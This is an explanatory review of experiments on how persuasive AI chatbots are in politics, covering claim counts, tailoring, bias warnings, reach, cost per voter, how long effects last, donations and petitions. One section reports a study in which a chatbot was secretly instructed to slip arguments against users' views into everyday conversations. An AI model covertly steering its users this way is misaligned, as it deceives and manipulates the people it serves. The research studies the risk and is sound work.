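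The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. One Llama model told to make up information was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the versions tested. Chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

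A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on which side it argues for. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opponent.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over human experts comes from how much it can write. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made some of the chatbots write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, AI's lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

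Slowing the AI down also cut the number of factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell only about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human. Conversations with the slowed AI had almost as many turns as those with the normal one, so people leaving early didn't cause the difference.

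Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. In the earlier British experiments, more claims also went with more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim.

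This makes a strong case that the amount of information matters, but it is easy to read too much into it:

- The 89 percent describes differences between the averages of 13 groups. It doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89 percent of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.
- The experiment changed speed and length together. It shows that at least one of them matters, but it can't separate the effect of more claims from the effect of longer messages or less time to think of objections.
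- Extra claims probably add less and less. At 0.3 points each, losing 25 claims should have cost AI 7.5 points, but it lost only 4.2.
- Something besides the number of claims must also help human persuaders. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which means they made only about five. The slowed AI made 12 and did no better.

Researchers also don't know why more claims would be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Fact-checking individual claims might help defend against this persuasion if people weigh each one, but would do little if the number of claims impresses them.

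A further experiment in Canada supports the idea that facts sometimes matter. When Lin and colleagues told a chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence, the share of people who said they would vote for him rose by 2.5 percentage points after a conversation with it, compared with 7.2 points when it could use facts. But the same restriction made no significant difference to votes for Mark Carney, or to first-round votes for either main candidate in Poland.

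### Tailoring the message to the person

Microtargeting means using information about individuals to choose what to say to them. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was accused of using it in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. AI makes it much cheaper because a chatbot can write a different message for every voter.

Some studies suggest that AI is more persuasive when it tailors its messages to the person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Matz and others in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personalities or political views. People found these messages more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more.

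The larger experiments on political opinions have found much smaller effects from personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version of it added more than 1 point. Some of the chatbots had the participant's age, gender, party, ideology and explanation of their views, so the small effect probably wasn't due to a lack of information.

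The two sides disagree less than it seems. Some of the favourable results measure donations, purchases or how persuasive a message seems, rather than changes in political opinion. A tailored message may also look effective only because the generic one it was compared with was poor. Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

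Coppock's argument would explain why tailoring adds so little. If most people respond to the same information in much the same way, giving each person different information gains little. But personal data can still help a campaign decide whom to contact. In the zoning example above, a message that moves everyone 5 points wins over 12 percent of the public. If the campaign could identify the people who start within 5 points of the line and contact only them, it would win over the same number of people with about an eighth as many conversations.

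### When people expect the chatbot to be biased

A persuader's opponents can also lower the share of people who are persuaded. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to talk each of them out of that belief in a three-round conversation.

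Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was biased against their own party. A stronger version of this warning added facts about Sam Altman's political donations and a photograph of him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans). Other participants read a general notice that AI can be biased, or no message.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore removed 28 percent of the effect, with a confidence interval from 16 to 40 percent. Both partisan warnings worked significantly better than the general notice about bias. (Orchinik and Rand found that a differently worded general warning, about AI's ability to persuade, cut opinion change by about half.)

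The warning also reduced the number of people who completely reversed their view. Among participants who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief and received no warning, 34.4 percent ended up not agreeing with it at all or choosing the economists' view instead. Among those who received the stronger warning, 22.1 percent did. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, so the 12-point difference is a fair measure of the warning's effect. The 34.4 percent isn't itself a persuasion rate, because every group talked to ChatGPT and some people might have changed their answers anyway.

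There was no evidence that the warning's effect depended on how much people trusted AI beforehand, how much they said they knew about the topic or how strongly they supported their party. Transcripts suggest that people who saw the stronger warning kept listening. They wrote more and argued back more, and their views still moved almost three-quarters as far as those of people who had seen no warning. Everything in the warning about Altman was true, so a rival campaign could use the same tactic without lying.

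## From experiment participants to the whole public

Most of the people in these experiments had agreed, usually for money, to discuss politics with a chatbot. A campaign or a hostile state has to persuade people who haven't agreed to this. In a 1992 book on public opinion, John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The share of a population that a message wins over is the share who receive it multiplied by the share of those people who accept it.

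Experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. For example, Chen and colleagues paid their participants and, in their second experiment, kept them on the page for at least 30 seconds. Such an experiment can measure how many people accept a message once they have received it, but not how many would receive it in ordinary life. The problem is old. Velez and colleagues cite a 1959 paper in which the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to reconcile the conflicting results of experiments and surveys on persuasion.

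Using averages for the two shares can mislead, because people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. Suppose a fifth of voters follow politics closely. A tenth of them would talk to a political chatbot, and it would win over 5 percent of those who did. Of the remaining voters, 1 percent would talk to it, and it would win over 20 percent of those who did. The chatbot would then win over 0.26 percent of all voters. Multiplying voters' average chance of talking to it (2.8 percent) by their average chance of being won over if they did (17 percent) would give 0.48 percent, nearly twice the right answer.

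### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users could be much subtler. To find out how well subtle influence would work, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and gave people reasons to use it for three months.

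They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, or fewer than one in a thousand. For the first four weeks the chatbot had no instructions about basic income. Participants planned trips and checked facts with it, and those who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences along. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

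- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and to leave the subject out if no opening came up. Every participant received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

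The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Without the additions, reaching that figure would have taken 11 more weeks.

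The mentions were also unevenly spread. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of them. If those mentions had been distributed at random, almost 90 percent of the group would have seen at least one. Instead, some people talked about money and work repeatedly, while others never did.

Velez and colleagues combined answers to three questions about basic income and measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One overt conversation moved opinions 0.36 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, and eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them 0.034. If opinions follow a bell curve, the first shift would move a person from the middle of the control group past about 14 percent of its members, and the second past about 1 percent. On the ballot-style question, these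 effects correspond to the 21 points and 1 point mentioned at the start.

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, and it is statistically significant only under the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance. On the ballot-style question, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and even 3.7 points is less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

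### Why the stealth arguments did so little

The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they ever saw an argument. It is the right figure for estimating how a secret instruction would affect a company's users as a whole, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the arguments were to the people who saw them.

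We can estimate the effect on the people reached by dividing the effect of assignment by the extra share of people reached, as in the canvassing formula. This is better than comparing only the people who saw an argument with the control group, because people who often discuss jobs and money with a chatbot differ from those who don't. Assignment to the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is lower than 60 percent because some mentions didn't argue that side. Dividing gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people reached, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136. The method assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through those conversations. If mentions that didn't count as arguments also persuaded people, 0.068 is too high.

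Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap. If the chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would have roughly doubled but still been less than a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. In Zaller's terms, failure at the first step roughly halved the effect, and weakness at the second step accounts for the rest of the gap.

The arguments were probably weak because they were short and incidental to the conversation. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone asking for help with a household budget may also have little reason to think hard about a passing remark on government policy.

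A separate test suggests that secrecy wasn't the main problem. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further towards its position than the balanced version did. That is five times the stealth effect on basic income, though the topics differed and the basic income effect was measured against an unrelated chat instead of a balanced chatbot.

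The change in opinion may also have faded between the argument and the survey. Among people who had an opening for a basic-income conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Among people with an opening in the previous seven days, it was 0.087. People's own behaviour determined who was in each group, so the difference is only weak evidence of fading.

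Having more persuasive conversations didn't visibly increase the effect on people's views. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to persuade them. The top third of the stealth group went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the top third's views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that extra conversations don't help, because if each one had the same tiny effect, the expected difference between the two thirds would be only about 0.03 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

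It helps to distinguish reaching people from persuading them. Stealth persuasion had a larger estimated effect on opponents of basic income (0.057) than on supporters (0.022) because supporters heard fewer arguments. Arguments for basic income were easier for the chatbot to slip in than arguments against it. The overt conversation moved supporters by 0.42, compared with 0.22 for opponents, so supporters do not appear to be more stubborn.

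### What users noticed

On a five-point scale, people in the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly higher than the control group did for seeming biased (by about 0.12 points) and for trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, but the researchers were paying them to use it, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have.

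Compared with a neutral chat, the overt chatbot raised perceived intent to persuade about twelve times as much as the stealth chatbot did. Velez and colleagues also took opening messages from real conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people like scored the stealth reply higher in 67 percent of pairs, and in 80 percent of those where the overt reply brought up basic income. A company could persuade more people by pushing harder, but it would risk annoying its users and getting caught. Outsiders can test a chatbot by sending it the same questions repeatedly and watching for new political content.

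In some respects the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, the subject fits naturally into conversations about work and money, and the researchers paid people to keep talking. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue.

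Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also steer the model towards slanted sources or train it to persuade, which had the largest effect in the British experiments. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks, and the consent form warned them that they might meet persuasive information. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about bias can reduce persuasion by a quarter or more. The result is therefore a reasonable guide to what a cautious company could do with a hidden instruction, but a poor one to what a company could do if it retrained its model or didn't mind being noticed.

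### How much paid panels exaggerate

Chatbots may also persuade people recruited through panels more easily than others who have the same conversation. Before launching the service, Velez and colleagues tested overt conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific. The DeepSeek model moved them by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. Among the voters recruited by email, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which is 64 percent of the DeepSeek effect and 44 percent of the Claude effect.

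This is one of the few comparisons of the two kinds of participant on the same issue, but the two tests also differed in other ways. They took place in different surveys, and the voters had been answering questions about basic income for weeks, which may have firmed up their views. The voters had also volunteered for a long study of AI, so they weren't very typical of the public either. As a working assumption, it seems sensible to cut a panel result by about half before applying it to other people who have the conversation, and to treat that figure as too high for anyone reluctant to have it.

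### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps to estimate what a campaign would pay for each additional supporter. They assumed that one conversation lastingly raises support by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect they had measured on immigration policy about a month after the conversation. Twenty conversations then yield one net supporter, so each supporter costs 20 times as much as a conversation.

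The researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbot in three ways. A Meta advertisement that offered no payment cost $199.74 and led 55 people to type at least one statement, or $3.63 each. Running the chatbot added about 5 cents, bringing the total to $3.68 per conversation and $74 per supporter. A second advertisement offered people a dollar. The advertisement and payments cost $264.35 for 102 conversations, which with the chatbot comes to $2.64 each and $53 per supporter. On Prolific, a conversation cost $2.39, or $48 per supporter. The often-quoted range of $48 to $74 comes from these figures.

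The $53 figure uses a generous definition of a conversation, and counting only conversations with at least two statements would raise it to $73. By this stricter count, 8,253 viewers produced 73 conversations. From that rate, Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters, or 0.04 percent of viewers. Prolific is cheaper per conversation but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 supporters.

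For comparison, Chen and colleagues priced a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals put the cost at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. The video used in the experiment had about the same lasting effect as the chatbot, 5 points, but people in a survey watch more carefully than people waiting for a YouTube clip. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which leaves an effect of 0.05 points. At 5 cents a view, that comes to $100 per supporter.

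They chose such a low figure because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion, and because Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments described the persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections as "minimal" in its title. But party loyalty is strong in general elections, and opinions on a policy such as in-state tuition may be easier to change. If the review justifies a steep discount for video, it also justifies one for chatbots that campaign for candidates.

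Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's experimental effect. The table shows the price per supporter if both methods keep the same percentage of their experimental effects.

| Effect that survives outside the experiment | Video | Chatbot, paid Meta advertisement | Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $53 | $74 |
| 60% | $2 | $88 | $123 |
| 14% | $7 | $377 | $526 |
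| 1% | $100 | $5,280 | $7,360 |

The published comparison is between the video price in the bottom row and the chatbot prices in the top row. Within each row, the video is over 50 times cheaper. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, the video is cheaper than the $48 Prolific conversation as long as the video keeps just over 2 percent of its own effect. If the video keeps 14 percent, the experts' median, the Prolific chatbot would need a lasting gain of about 33 points, instead of 5, to match the video's price.

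Applying the same discount to video and the chatbot would also be unfair, because much of the discount on video is for people who don't pay attention. The chatbot's price already accounts for them, since Chen and colleagues counted only people who typed something. For the Meta users, the rough factor of 44 to 64 percent from the basic-income tests would be fairer. It raises the chatbot's price to about $80 to $170, still well above $7.

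Two other choices raised the estimated cost of persuading people with video. In Google's own data, non-skippable advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would lower the estimate to between $5 and $16 per supporter, even with the 1 percent assumption. The experts estimated how much of the immediate effect would remain a day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied those estimates to an effect that had already faded for about a month, so they may have counted some fading twice.

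Chen and colleagues called this a bounding exercise, and their assumptions suit that purpose. They gave chatbots nearly every advantage and still concluded that chatbots didn't pose a substantially greater threat than ordinary campaigning, because so few people would talk to them. The problem is that others quote the result as a best guess. Simon uses nearly the same range to argue that AI has made persuasion "dirt cheap". Writing the arguments has become cheap, but on these figures finding someone to read them costs more than half the price of a conversation.

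### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns tried another way of starting conversations in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them despite being personally against AI, and called the choice probably the most complicated decision of the campaign.

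In the campaign where 1.7 percent of voters replied to the chatbot's texts, 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli. If the campaign texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long. If everyone who replied were as easy to persuade as the participants in Lin and colleagues' American and Canadian experiments, the campaign would gain about 24 to 120 votes.

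Voters can also start conversations with AI themselves. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations Americans had with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for about 5.75 percent. On the researchers' own service, about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms.

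Those are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have at least one such conversation is larger. If elections came up at random in 0.51 percent of conversations, someone who had 65 conversations, as people in the stealth group did over eight weeks, would have a 28 percent chance of discussing them at least once. The chance of asking for a voting recommendation would be under 1 percent. The true shares of people are probably lower, because political conversations are likely to cluster among a few people, as mentions of basic income did.

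The table compares these routes. It mixes effects measured at different times, so only the large differences mean much.

| Route | People who get the argument | Net change among them | Net change among everyone targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt conversation in a survey, Velez and colleagues | 100% | 21% | 21% |
| Stealth arguments in a chatbot already in use, Velez and colleagues | 51% | about 2% | about 1%, possibly zero |
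| Meta advertisement offering $1, Chen and colleagues | 0.9% | 5% (assumed) | 0.04% |
| AI text messages, reply rate from Tadepalli | 1.7% | 1.4–7.2% (assumed) | 0.02–0.12% |

Stealth persuasion uses the weakest arguments, and its effect looks small compared with that of a survey experiment. But it reaches by far the largest audience, so its estimated effect on the targeted population is many times larger than that of the text messages or the advertisement. The true effect may be zero, and only a company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone able to tamper with one, could use this method. Still, 1 percent of a large user base is a lot of people, so it would be wrong to conclude from the experiment that hidden instructions don't matter.

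### Why the polls reveal so little

Tadepalli also looked for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side. If those ads had changed many minds, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

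This makes an enormous late swing from AI advertising less likely, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects. Polls miss for many reasons, such as which kinds of people answer them and how pollsters guess who will vote. A four-point error from those causes would hide a gain of 0.1 points, or even 1 point, from AI.

If an advertisement won over voters in September and they stayed won over, October polls would already include them, so their votes would not come as a surprise on election day. Nobody knows what would have happened without the advertisements, either. Republicans might have done even worse, and a party may spend more because it expects to lose.

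The AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of the laboratory results. The experiments found large effects from long conversations full of factual claims, whereas the advertisements were pictures and video that viewers couldn't argue with. If the advertisements failed to persuade people, that would show only that cheap production doesn't guarantee persuasion.

A polling error in the other direction would have been just as hard to interpret. If Republicans had beaten their polls by four points, many people would have credited AI, with no better evidence than there is that Democratic chatbots caused the actual result.

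### Skill, attention and the missing effects

Nobody in this dispute denies that AI is more persuasive than people in experiments such as those of Hackenburg and colleagues. The disagreement is about why so little of that power is visible outside experiments, and how long that will remain true.

Tadepalli attributes the gap between test results and real-world events to the experiments, calling them "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the chatbot by default, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. Persuasion is one of the few hard-to-grade skills for which people can compare test results with real-world events, so Tadepalli also sees the gap as a reason to doubt that AI's success in tests of other such skills, including AI research, will carry over.

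The basic-income experiment supports part of this. Getting people into the right conversation was hard, and the overt effect was smaller among emailed voters than among Prolific users. But it was still 21 points on a yes-or-no question, among people who had used the service for three months and mostly held a view that the chatbot argued against. Weakly held beliefs don't seem to be the whole explanation, because people with stronger views should then have moved far less. They may have moved somewhat less, but the evidence for that depends on how the researchers analysed the data.

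Simon emphasizes attention, arguing that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The advertising and texting figures strongly support the claim about attention. The claim about existing views is less convincing for policies, since conversations have moved many people who began on the other side, but it fits views of American presidential candidates well.

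Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world impact more weight than the experiments, and so rates AI low. Linch also expects experiments to miss some of what AI can do, because published studies lag behind the newest models and ethical rules limit what researchers can try. But Linch thinks the charity experiment overstates AI's advantage, because the donations were fractions of a pound and may not reflect how people make larger gifts.

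Under Linch's broad definition, which includes attracting an audience, a chatbot that 98 percent of voters ignore is a poor persuader. But their ignoring it isn't evidence of how well it changes the minds of people who do listen. If it does that well, it would need only an audience to become dangerous, without first having to improve.

That audience could grow, though Simon expects the bottlenecks to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future. Velez and colleagues are less sure, because people may come to use chatbots more in daily life and for help with elections. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to rise if it becomes easier to bring people into persuasive conversations. Several of the researchers who ran the large British experiments had already described people's willingness to have long political discussions outside a survey as a "critical bottleneck".

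The likely effects are too small to detect in election results, even with closer analysis. Suppose a campaign texted a random half of its list and later surveyed everyone. To bring the margin of error down to 0.1 points, it would need about 1.9 million answers from each half. A much better design would randomise people after they reply, giving half of them a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only answers questions about where and when to vote. With 3,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points, small enough to detect the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, the campaign would have to text about 350,000 voters, and more if some of those who replied skipped the later survey.

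## Whether changed opinions last and lead to action

To calculate retention, researchers divide the effect at a later survey by the effect right after the conversation. If people who talked to a chatbot differ from the control group by 10 points right after the conversation and by 4 points a month later, retention is 40 percent.

To calculate how much of a persuasive effect lasts, researchers have to measure the immediate and later effects in the same people. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users enjoy arguing about politics and move 16 points, while the other half move 8, for an average of 12. A month later, only the first half answer the survey, and their effect has fallen to 8 points. They have kept half of their original effect, but dividing 8 by the full group's average of 12 would put retention at 67 percent. The survey can't show how much of the effect remains among those who didn't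 answer.

### Ten months after the conversation

The longest follow-up so far found that most of the persuasive effect disappears. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from their experiments on political opinions to rate the same statements again. About two-thirds (2,782 people) did so, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14 percent of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

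The margins of error are too wide to conclude that AI's effects last longer than those of human persuaders. The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or roughly 3 to 26 percent of its initial effect. The interval for humans reaches 1.9 points, also 26 percent of their initial effect. If humans had kept 14 percent, as AI did, their later effect would have been about 1 point, too small for this survey to detect. AI was still 1.5 points ahead of humans, but if both effects had faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.8 points ahead, which is within the margin of error.

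The five-week follow-up by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the effects of the chatbots and the human video fade at about the same rate. On a five-point scale, the chatbots' effect on immigration views fell from 0.363 to 0.206, and the video's fell from 0.349 to 0.196. The chatbots therefore kept 57 percent of their initial effect, and the video kept 56 percent.

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for signs that AI's effects fade faster and found none. They had some reason to expect faster fading, because AI's long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people change without much thought tend not to last.

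### Why retention ranges from 14 to 100 percent

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. In most later studies of political opinions, the effects faded more.

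| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | Willingness to admit one may be wrong | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
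| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ten British policies | Typically 10 months | 14% |

Some of these figures are very imprecise. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a retention of 1.02, but with 400 participants the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5. In the side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101, but the margin of error around the later figure is so wide that the effect may have faded almost completely or not at all. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested chatbots that favoured either following moral rules or judging actions by their consequences. Both shifted people's moral views for at least two weeks. The effect of the rule-following chatbot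 faded somewhat. The other chatbot's effect showed no significant fading, but only about 64 people were in that group, so it may have faded too.

Time explains part of the range. The one-month and ten-month studies of British political issues are the most alike, since both used conversations full of facts and measured agreement on a 0–100 scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that roughly 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 0.01 percent would remain after ten months, but the ten-month study found that 14 percent did. So the effect seems to fade quickly in the first month and then by about 10 percent a month. At those rates, a campaign that talks to people two months before an election would keep about a third of its effect. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different models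 and issues, and some of the early loss may come from people who had only agreed out of politeness.

How long a changed opinion lasts probably also depends on the subject. A person who learns why a particular conspiracy theory is physically impossible may seldom hear anyone defend it again, whereas someone who has changed their mind about immigration will keep hearing the other side from politicians and friends. Nobody has tested this by following up both subjects in the same experiment, but there is evidence that opposing arguments can undo AI persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. Belief rose substantially, and later corrections reversed the rise. The retention figures above therefore depend on how much opposition people met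 after the conversation.

Dropout is a smaller problem in the ten-month study than in the five-week one. In the ten-month study, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the immediate and later effects from the same conversations, and the participants who returned had at first moved about as far as everyone else. In the five-week study, the immediate effect appears to include all 5,198 participants, but only 3,412 returned. If those who dropped out had not moved at all, those who returned must have moved an average of 0.55 points at first, and retention would be 37 percent instead of 57 percent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how far off the 57 percent figure could be.

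The share of people who change sides can also fade faster than the average shift. The gain on Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no measure fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38 percent of it remained, compared with 57 percent on the scale. The scale averages three questions, so the two measures aren't perfectly comparable. Still, someone who only just changed sides after talking to the chatbot has to move back only a little to return to their original side.

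It is therefore risky to assume that the number of people persuaded falls at the same rate as the average shift on an opinion scale. By the earlier estimate, AI persuaded about a third of the people who opposed the British policies. If that share fell at that rate, about 5 percent of initial opponents would still be persuaded ten months later, but the true share could well be lower.

### Persuading people to give money

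In their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI's instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average share of the £1 bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6.

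AI was more than three times as good as the canvassers at raising money, but it didn't persuade three times as many people. The share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI. Even if those extra donors had all given the full pound, they would account for only 6 points of AI's 14.7-point lead. Most of the lead came from larger gifts, which a count of persuaded people wouldn't measure.

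About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 bonus. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The control group started with only 341 people, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect, but most of the original 21.3-point effect had clearly disappeared.

The charity kept the money from the first round. Whether persuasion lasts hardly matters to someone who wants a single donation, signature or purchase, but it does matter for anything people have to do later or repeatedly, such as voting or giving every month.

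### Persuading people to sign petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a more political act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

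After conversations averaging about seven minutes, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. In the second experiment, about one in five people therefore signed because of the conversation.

In the second experiment, which compared eight sets of instructions for the chatbot, what worked best for changing opinions did not work best for getting signatures. Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the chatbot choose among all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

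Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.18. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, it was 0.05, or almost no relationship.

These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign than others. The correlations are also very uncertain. With only eight points to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and with 15 it could be as high as 0.55. All eight sets of instructions had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

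A better reason to separate opinion from action is that the chatbots changed them in different people. Changes in opinion came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Facts could give non-supporters reasons to agree. Supporters had little need for more facts, but a direct request and a plan could get them to act. The researchers found this split in an exploratory analysis, and supporters' lack of room to move up the opinion scale doesn't fully explain it.

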